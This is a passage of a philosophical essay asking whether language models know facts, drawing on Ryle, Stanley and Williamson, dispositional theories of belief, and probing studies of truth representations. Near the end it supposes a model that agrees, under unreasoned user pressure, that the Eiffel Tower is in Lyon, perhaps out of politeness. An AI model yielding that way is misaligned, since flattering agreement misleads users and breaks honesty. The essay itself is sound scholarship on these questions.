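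The same problem affects reasoning. Suppose a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More statements won't help, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from others. A language model with an encyclopedia in its prompt would need the same ability, and its weights would have to supply it. So some of what the weights do would resemble know-how even if every fact were in the prompt.

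### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view in "Knowing How" (2001). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains how they reply to the regress, building on earlier work by Carl Ginet. The regress needs two assumptions. The first is that every action uses know-how, but this seems true only of intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, unlike a clumsy person who trips. If people can consider a proposition without intending to, doing so needs no know-how, and the regress stops. The second assumption is that people must consider a fact to use it. Ginet points out that someone leaving a room may turn the doorknob automatically and still be using the knowledge that turning it opens the door.

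Critics have looked for versions of the regress that survive this reply. Remembering to check a car's blind spot is intelligent even if the driver doesn't do it intentionally, so perhaps unintentional mental acts need know-how too. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that Stanley's later suggestion that automatic mechanisms stop the regress doesn't adequately account for skillful action.

Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way you could swim. Part of their evidence is grammatical. "Mary knows how to swim" resembles "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find one is knowing a fact that answers a question. However, Russian has a separate verb for know-how that never takes a question or a that-clause, so English grammar may not be a good guide.

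The main objection is that such facts seem too easy to learn. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You believe this, and it is true, but you would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that you must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching from the side doesn't give you. Several philosophers find this notion obscure or suspect that it already assumes know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. But anyone who represents swimming in this way is thereby able to swim, so critics can still ask whether know-how consists in the ability rather than in knowing the fact.

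Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, their view doesn't show that a language model knows facts about the tower. A model that knew how to continue a text would know that this is a way to continue the text, which is not a fact about the tower.

### Is knowing that a kind of knowing how?

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, reverse the explanation. On their account, knowing a fact consists in knowing how to do four things, and in exercising that know-how:

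- represent the fact
- ground the representation in the fact itself
- use the representation to guide action when needed
- store traces of it

The requirement to exercise the know-how is meant to guarantee truth. You may be very good at telling when your dog is in front of you, but if he is elsewhere, you can't know that he is in front of you. You only have the ability to gain that knowledge.

Piccinini and Hetherington point out that knowing how and knowing that can each be analyzed in terms of the other. If knowing how to swim is knowing that something is a way to swim, and knowing that something is so is knowing how to represent it accurately, we can keep substituting one for the other forever without learning anything. They conclude that we have to look at mechanisms, and they borrow a standard from Jerry Fodor. A system that works by executing stored instructions knows that those operations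 are the ones to perform, while a system that has wired itself to perform them without such instructions knows how. Neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain like a processor that fetches instructions from a separate memory. Brains learn by changing the same circuits that do the computing, so Piccinini and Hetherington take know-how to be basic.

The software that runs a transformer executes the same instructions whatever the network has learned. Training changes only the weights, which are part of the computation. By Fodor's standard, the network therefore looks more like a brain than a conventional program.

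Piccinini and Hetherington say that a stored trace may be a configuration of connection weights that does not explicitly represent a fact but activates a representation of it under suitable conditions. They call this "dispositional knowing that". Weights could then store knowledge even if, as Ramsey argues, they represent nothing, provided that they produce the right activations.

It is less clear that a language model meets the grounding condition. Piccinini and Hetherington write about animals, which build models of their surroundings, act on them, and correct them when the results are unexpected. A language model trained only on text has no such contact with the Eiffel Tower. But most people who know where the tower is also learned it from other people's words. If the language model's grounding is worse than theirs, it must be because they can connect those words to towers and cities they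 have seen. Piccinini and Hetherington mention evidence that networks trained only on language build internal models of what the language describes.

### Does a skill exclude knowledge of a fact?

The argument that a model merely knows how to continue text has two weak steps. One is the assumption that every ability is know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Katherine Hawley's example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way Susie unconsciously taps on the cigarette pack. Susie reliably annoys Joe whenever she tries, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* discusses a dancer whose dance happens to match, move for move, a version of Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. The dancer can perform the poem but doesn't know how to. If know-how requires being able to do the thing intentionally, as many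 philosophers think, then someone who doubts that a model knows facts should also hesitate to say that it knows how to do things. Cummins denied that rubber bands know how to stretch for a similar reason.

The more serious mistake is to infer from a model's know-how that it doesn't know the fact. A tour guide knows how to get visitors to the Eiffel Tower partly because he knows where it is. The connections in a human brain also give people abilities, and people still know facts.

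Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how concerns what people can do. On his view, then, finding no stored sentence in a network's weights wouldn't show that the network knew no facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns that framing the dispute over this distinction in terms of mental representations begs the question against him.

The fact that a language model learns gradually doesn't show that it acquires only skills. Ryle also observed that people learn skills gradually but can learn a fact all at once, and training, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, looks more like practice than like being told something. But Piccinini and Hetherington cite research suggesting that the brain can acquire knowledge of what things are both quickly and through the slow kind of learning that psychologists associate with habits.

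Ryle held that knowing a fact requires know-how. In his example, he once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it as part of a list. But when told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't say how far it is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. He writes that a person knows a fact only if they can "intelligently exploit" it, and he contrasts the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession".

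If Ryle is right, knowing a fact may just be the ability to use it correctly in many different situations. Saying that a language model "knows how to continue text" is then compatible with saying that it knows facts. Everything the model outputs is text, so the phrase fits however much the model knows, just as "knows how to make sounds" fits any witness in court. For the disagreement to be testable, a skeptic has to claim that the model's skill is narrow, so that it works with familiar phrases but fails when a task needs the fact itself.

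### Telling a narrow skill from knowledge

Which tests matter depends partly on what knowledge is. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions, worked out how each might apply to language models, and surveyed 100 philosophers. They found inconsistencies and gaps in how language model research treats knowledge. Still, most definitions require that what someone knows is true, and Ryle and Cummins both tie knowledge or belief to use in reasoning.

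Knowing that and knowing how are easiest to tell apart when a skilled continuation of a text would be false. Suppose the author of a travel diary believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon. A skilled continuation would keep the mistake. A model that writes "Lyon" in the diary, but answers that the tower is in Paris when someone asks whether the author is right, distinguishes what the text says from where the tower is. Current chatbots can easily do this for famous landmarks. Even if the second answer is just another continuation, as a skeptic could object, the skill of continuing text then includes telling true statements from false ones, and it is hard to see what the skeptic thinks is missing. The test is harder when most texts repeat the same error, because a model that followed the majority would fail it.

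Ryle's Nettlebed example tests whether someone can use a fact as a premise. GPT-J often failed a similar test, even though it could recall each fact separately. By Ryle's standard, it had only "museum-possession" of many of those facts, meaning that it had them but couldn't use them. But GPT-J is an early model, so its failures are weak evidence about current models.

It also matters whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. Once it has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it can use that sentence as a premise, however the weights produced it. A stricter test would require an immediate answer and use facts that never appear together in the training text. For example, researchers could train a model on some documents that give the birthplaces of invented people and others that name invented rivers in those towns, then ask which river flows through a person's birthplace. Since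 the model could not have memorized the answer, it would have to use one stored fact to find the other. A model that succeeded only when it wrote out the steps would still know the facts in an ordinary sense, just as people who need pen and paper for a long sum still know the numbers.

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) report a small test of whether GPT-4's correct answers carry over to new wording. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 wrongly said in eight of ten attempts that balancing a cube on a sphere is easier. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well with rarer phrases. We would expect this result if the model had only a narrow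 skill. However, the test used one pair of questions and a model from 2023, and a newer model's success on the same pair would be weak evidence because the example is now in print.

A failure to transfer can also have a less damaging explanation, which is that someone has the knowledge but can't yet apply it to the new task. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* compares a sliding-tile puzzle with a letter-sorting game that has exactly the same structure. Someone who has learned a method for winning the letter game could use it to solve the puzzle, but only after finding out how to translate one into the other. Similarly, a woman who loses her sight keeps her knowledge of spelling and grammar but has to learn braille before she can read again.

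Similarly, a model that has learned a fact from English text but can't state it in Korean may lack the fact, or may have it but be unable to retrieve it when asked in Korean. To test for transfer, researchers could teach a model invented facts only in English and ask about them in Korean, after checking that it answers other Korean questions well. Even the names would look different, because the two languages use different scripts. A right answer would be very hard to explain as a habit of completing familiar phrases, since no Korean text would have put those words together. The models that could recite a biography but not answer questions about it would probably fail this test, because they failed an easier one in English.

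The last test is whether a model's answers respond to evidence. Ryle distinguishes drill, which teaches a circus seal its tricks, from training, which teaches a soldier to read maps and to notice and correct his own mistakes. We could tell a model that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, citing an official announcement in one prompt and an obvious joke in another. If the model accepted both equally, it would only be repeating its prompt. If it accepted the announcement but doubted the joke, it would be weighing evidence, and it should also conclude from the announcement that the tower is in Italy.

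In an ordinary deployed model, this kind of revision lasts only as long as the conversation, because the weights don't change. But some people with severe amnesia still know many things they learned before, even though they can't form lasting new memories. So the lack of lasting revision limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't show that the model knew nothing already.

A model could pass these tests for the Eiffel Tower and fail them for an obscure founder whose birth date it can state in only one phrase. So the answer may vary across what a model has learned.

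### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul propose a middle position. They grant language models instrumental knowledge, which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A model has it if it can identify the task in a prompt, such as translation or comparison, and reliably give roughly true and relevant answers. People also have worldly knowledge, which requires a world model, an internal structure that preserves the causal structure of some part of the world. Someone with worldly knowledge of the ball and the box knows which is easier because they can work out how the objects would move.

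Next-word prediction might produce world models too. A model has too few weights to store all its training text, so training has to compress that text. One efficient way to compress many descriptions of falling objects would be to capture how objects fall. Yildirim and Paul's best evidence is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on moves from randomly played Othello games. The training data included no boards, yet the researchers could read the state of every square from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

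That training took more than a million games on a board with only 64 squares, and Yildirim and Paul doubt that the result extends easily to ordinary language. In one study of color words, the similarities inside a model correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the similarities people perceive. Yildirim and Paul expect language models to have mostly instrumental knowledge and some limited worldly knowledge, with the amount depending on how much the training tasks required.

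The Othello model also shows how one network could have both kinds of knowledge. Its activations represent the position in a particular game, which is a matter of fact. Its weights let it work out that position from the moves, which is more like know-how. This division fits the Eiffel Tower example less well, because the weights have to supply the location itself rather than work it out from information in the prompt.

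The argument from compression doesn't apply to arbitrary facts such as Marie Curie's birthday, which can't be compressed. But people don't simulate anything to recall a birthday either. If their knowledge of it is worldly, that must be because they understand what births and dates are. Whether a model has worldly knowledge of the birthday would then depend mainly on what else it knows, and very little on how its weights store the date.

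Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024) that language models lack even instrumental knowledge. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and a language model is likewise a tool that people use for their own purposes. They add that psychologists normally use "instrumental" for what animals learn from the effects of their own actions, and that prediction can't provide this kind of knowledge. Someone who watches colored lights on a wall may learn that green follows red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would make them change.

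The example of the lights is a good reason not to infer causal understanding from prediction. It is less relevant to plain facts, since someone can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without understanding what causes anything. The comparison with a map fits less well when a language model works as an agent, because a map never acts on what it shows, whereas an agent can book a trip to Paris. Goddu and colleagues would reply that the task is still ours. But travel agents also work on other people's tasks, and we still think they know things about Paris.

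This disagreement is about more than the experiments. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some people still credit language models with humanlike capacities while others see shallow pattern matching, and they trace the dispute to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are. Goddu and colleagues hold that language models "do not really do anything at all". A thing that does nothing has no know-how, so other skeptics can't accept this position and also say that a model merely knows how to continue text.

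## Would a dispositional theory of belief end the dispute?

Skeptics often say that a language model has only dispositions to produce certain answers. On a dispositional theory of belief, that could be enough for the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. To deny that it has this belief, a skeptic would have to name a relevant disposition that the model lacks.

### Thin ice and overdrawn accounts

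Ryle gave an early version of the theory in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that believing the ice is dangerously thin is a tendency to say so, to object when others deny it, and to draw conclusions from it. It is also a tendency to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters.

Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, defends Ryle with the example of a bank balance, which is a complicated set of dispositions. The bank will honor a customer's payments up to a limit, charge him a certain amount, and let him withdraw cash from its machines. A financial genius could know everything worth knowing about balances without knowing how banks keep track of them. Dennett describes a customer who mistakenly thinks a balance must be a substance. When the bank tells him that his account is overdrawn by £200.43, he decides that it must be holding that amount of "anti-cash"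 in a container with his name on it. When he deposits £300.46, he imagines the cash and the anti-cash annihilating each other and leaving £100.03.

If beliefs are like balances, asking where in its weights a model keeps its belief about the Eiffel Tower may be like asking where the bank keeps the anti-cash. But Dennett warns against taking the comparison too literally, because a bank can spell out exactly what it will do for a customer, while nobody can list everything a vain person is disposed to do. Ryle also assumed that discoveries about the brain would do little to answer his questions. Dennett says this might have been true if brains were not so much more complicated than banks.

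### Stereotypes and in-between cases

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) develops the theory in more detail. Each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there for a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions are behavioral, phenomenal (consciously felt) and cognitive, respectively. Having a belief means matching its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

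The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A stingy host who hides his beer from a thirsty guest still believes he has some. Schwitzgebel treats the host's stinginess as an excusing condition, because the host would go back to acting like someone with beer once the guest left. There is no exact rule for what counts as an excuse, but the same is true of most generalizations, such as that traffic in Los Angeles slows at five o'clock.

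Some people only partly match a stereotype. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him of it and sees through his denials. She feels confident on both occasions, in opposite directions, so she isn't just unsure. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described what she is disposed to do, think and feel, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

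The language models that Gu and colleagues edited often wrote the new answer to an open question but chose the old one from a list. A dispositionalist can describe this pattern without deciding which answer the model really believes.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute that in-between cases give the theory an advantage. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offer a competing explanation, that someone like Geraldine has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate parts of memory and uses them on different occasions. This is plausible for the edited models, since the old fact often seems to survive in other layers or under other keys. It also explains why the model's dispositions are mixed, whereas the dispositional theory only describes the mixture.

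### Is there room between realism and elimination?

In a 1988 commentary on Dennett, Stich argued that no dispositional theory can show that beliefs exist if the mind contains nothing like them. He held that beliefs would be fully real internal states if the best theory of the mind posits sentence-like representations, or if it is a connectionist theory to which ordinary talk of beliefs reduces, much as parts of chemistry reduce to physics. But if the best theory is connectionist and no such reduction works, Stich concluded, there are no beliefs. Making good predictions by talking about beliefs wouldn't show that they exist, because discredited theories made good predictions too. Nor would continuing to talk about them, since atheists can use the legal phrase "acts of God" without believing in God.

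A dispositionalist can reply that the third possibility eliminates beliefs only if people ordinarily posit inner items when they talk about beliefs, and the true theory leaves those items out. The customer's overdraft is still real after he learns that there is no anti-cash. "Act of God" is different because, taken literally, it means that God caused the storm.

Stich could answer that people ordinarily think of beliefs as inner causes. Egan agrees, since "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" seems to explain in the same way as "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded." Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, replies that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

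Even if Egan is right about this, Stich's list is incomplete. Egan treats beliefs as inner causes without requiring any particular mechanism. This is weaker than the full realism Stich had in mind, but it doesn't eliminate beliefs. A language model could easily have beliefs in this sense, because its own weights and activations cause its answers.

### A machine that looks up its conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) objects that the right behavior can have the wrong sort of cause. Its example is a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in that hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and sends its next line. It would converse as well as its programmers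 could, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation ran to 1,000 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be conceivable, but it does show that a language model, with perhaps a trillion weights, isn't a machine of this kind.

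A model may still use something like look-up for a single arbitrary fact, such as Marie Curie's birthday. But Block's example is about general intelligence, and it doesn't show that retrieving a fact by look-up rules out believing it.

In one response open to dispositionalists, Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the original example's machine shows its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behavior rather than its inner process. The machine could not reliably tell the judge the time, for instance, and it would have no replies once the hour was over.

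The other response is that the machine lacks some dispositions that conversation doesn't reveal. If it has no conscious experiences, it lacks a large part of the stereotype for any belief, so Schwitzgebel could count it as an in-between case at best. Someone who thinks only behavior matters can't give this response. Schwitzgebel points out that on that view, even a thing made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer.

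### The case for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that beliefs are relations to mental representations, and that psychologists need these representations to explain what people do. In an old experiment they cite, people sort playing cards faster and make fewer mistakes when asked for the spades and clubs than when asked for the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both instructions refer to the same cards, so the difference must come from how people represent the task. Saying that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly only restates the result without explaining it.

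Causation also raises a problem for dispositional theories. A glass breaks because something hits it and its structure then determines what happens, not because of its fragility alone. If a representation plays the part of that structure when someone acts on a belief, the representation explains the action. A dispositionalist who accepts this seems to differ from a representationalist only in name.

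Schwitzgebel answers that such findings belong to the science of human minds, while a theory of belief should also cover aliens and machines. He imagines two friends who both act, feel and reason like people who find plaid dungarees hideous, although their minds work differently inside. We would want a word for what they share, and he thinks "belief" is that word. He adds in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalists have trouble specifying which representation causes a given action. If a tourist takes a train to see the Eiffel Tower, the cause might be a representation that the tower is in Paris, that it is in the capital of France, or that it is near the last stop.

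The card experiment is good evidence that representations help explain human dispositions, but it doesn't show that a creature with the same dispositions and a different mechanism would have no beliefs. It also gives little support to the view that weights represent, because the sorters keep their instructions in mind as they work. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the activations that a prompt produces.

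Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose speed as a test for stored beliefs. They predict that people will judge "There are eight planets" faster than "There are fewer than 127 planets", because they have stored the first and must infer the second. This test is hard to apply to a standard transformer, which runs through all its layers for every token, whether the answer is stored or inferred.

### Causal bases without content

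An older objection is that a belief doesn't lead to any particular behavior by itself. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will go to Paris to see it only if they want to see it, and will say where it is only if they want to be truthful. Any list of the dispositions that make up the belief therefore has to mention other mental states, which is circular if the aim is to define all mental states in terms of behavior. Schwitzgebel avoids this circularity because he doesn't try to define all mental states that way.

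Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, shows that even a strict behaviorist can avoid it, by referring to the causal bases of dispositions. Schlosser's example is pain, but the method also works for a belief. We say that there are internal states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that

x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause trips to Paris

x₁ and x₃ together tend to cause the answer "Paris" to questions about the tower

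and that a system has the belief if it is in state x₁. Here x₂ plays the part of wanting to see the tower and x₃ the part of wanting to be truthful, but the definition never uses those words. (A realistic version would need many more states and effects.) In a language model, x₁ could be a set of weights. The definition would then mention the weights without implying that they represent anything.

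Schlosser still rejects behaviorism, because behaviorists do not accept mental representations. People can intend to move to another town before they have any idea how, so they are not disposed to produce any particular behavior. Silent speech and mental images are also a problem for behaviorism, because they are mental events and not behavior. The broader dispositional theory can accommodate all of these, since its stereotypes include dispositions to make plans and to have silent thoughts. Schlosser could object that silent thoughts are active representations, but a dispositionalist can accept this and still deny that having a belief consists in storing a representation.

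### Which of a model's dispositions count?

A language model may have no conscious experiences, and then it could not fully match a stereotype that includes feelings. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief\*", pronounced with the asterisk, for a state like belief that doesn't require consciousness. (David Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose.) Roughly, a model believes\* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if:

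- it consistently says so when asked directly
- it often says so, or something that fits, when the fact bears on another topic
- it rarely denies the fact or says that it doesn't know
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions, such as that the tower is in France
- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives evidence against the fact

A language model's most basic dispositions are its next-token probabilities, since everything else it does comes from them. But these probabilities don't directly measure belief. A model continuing the mistaken travel diary, for example, should give "Lyon" a high probability.

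The probabilities aren't degrees of confidence either. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, and the software picks between them at random in those proportions. If asked the same question ten times, the model will flatly state "Paris" about seven times and "Lyon" about three. This makes it more like Geraldine than like a person who is 70% confident, who would say "probably Paris" every time.

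A chatbot's answers as an assistant are better evidence of what it believes. Training gives it a fairly steady role in which it is supposed to answer questions truthfully, and we can treat this role as its normal condition. If it then plays a character who thinks the tower is in Lyon, the role-play is an excuse, like the host's stinginess. A model without this training has no normal role, so it is much harder to say which of its answers to excuse.

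A model's actions are useful evidence because they show whether it relies on what it says. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that keeps a patient's pills in a drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot goes to the old drawer and asks whether anyone has moved them. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were still in the drawer. An agent that answers "Paris" and also books trains to Paris for people who want to see the tower matches more of the stereotype than a model that only answers questions.

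### When the answers change

In informal checks, Schwitzgebel found that chatbots answered some questions inconsistently. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, explained that the atomic number must be 27 and repeated iron, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and settled on cobalt. On other tries, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles over eggs, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. Schwitzgebel concludes that the models probably had no beliefs\* on these matters, though he finds language models very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

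These checks have no error rates, and newer models have replaced both chatbots, so the checks mainly illustrate how to apply the theory. Gu and colleagues ran more systematic tests, in which edits succeeded less often when the question was reworded. But these tests measure how well an edit works, and a model may be much more consistent about facts it learned from thousands of ordinary texts.

It also matters why an answer changes. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording but wrongly in another, it matches only part of the stereotype for the belief, and we should say which part. If its answer changes because it has been given a different role, the change may not be evidence against the belief.

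The effect of pressure is harder to judge. Suppose a user keeps insisting, without giving a reason, that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, and the model finally agrees. What it does next can help us interpret the agreement. If it still plans the user's trip to Paris, it may have agreed only to be polite. If it plans a trip to Lyon, its dispositions have changed without new evidence, which counts against saying it had a stable belief.

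### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's activations instead. They grant that on many accounts belief requires no internal representation. Their reasons for looking inside are practical. To find out what people believe, researchers can offer them bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change anything inside a model. (Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, which is less true now that models work as agents.)

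They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model outputs. A common tool is a probe, which is a separate, usually simple program that tries to read the tag from the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to some degree:

- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
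- **Coherence:** the tags are logically consistent and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tags in producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe has detected truth. Some earlier probes had done well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about as well as guessing would do if half the sentences were true. The probes had apparently found some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

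Researchers can test whether a model uses the tag by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the tag.

This approach and the dispositional theory can give different answers. A model might behave exactly like a believer while tracking truth differently for each subject. Schwitzgebel would say it has beliefs\*. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation. They agree more about a tag that has no effect on anything the model would ever do, since it would fail the test of use and make no difference to the model's dispositions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* combines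 the two approaches by examining both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

Even a perfect truth tag would tell us little about weights, because the tag is a pattern of activation.

### The bank's records

A dispositional theory can settle whether a model believes\* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model probably does, since the fact is so well known. Whether it believes this in the full sense may depend on whether it is conscious, which we may not be able to determine from its weights and answers.

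The theory does not settle whether the weights represent the fact, as the bank example helps to show. A modern bank has a record of each balance, which its software reads and updates. Another bank could keep its records on paper and treat its customers in exactly the same way. A balance is not a substance in a vault, nor is it identical to either record, but there is still a fact about what records each bank keeps. Someone who has to correct an error, or work out which accounts a damaged disk will affect, needs to know what those records are.

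On Davies's account, two networks that always give the same answers can still differ in tacit knowledge, because their answers can have different internal causes. A dispositionalist would say both believe\* the same things. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves such differences out of his theory, because he does not think neural states or low-level architecture are part of what makes something a belief.

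Schwitzgebel presented the theory as a supplement to representational theories in cognitive science. Someone who accepts it can still side with Ramsey or with O'Brien and Opie about the weights.
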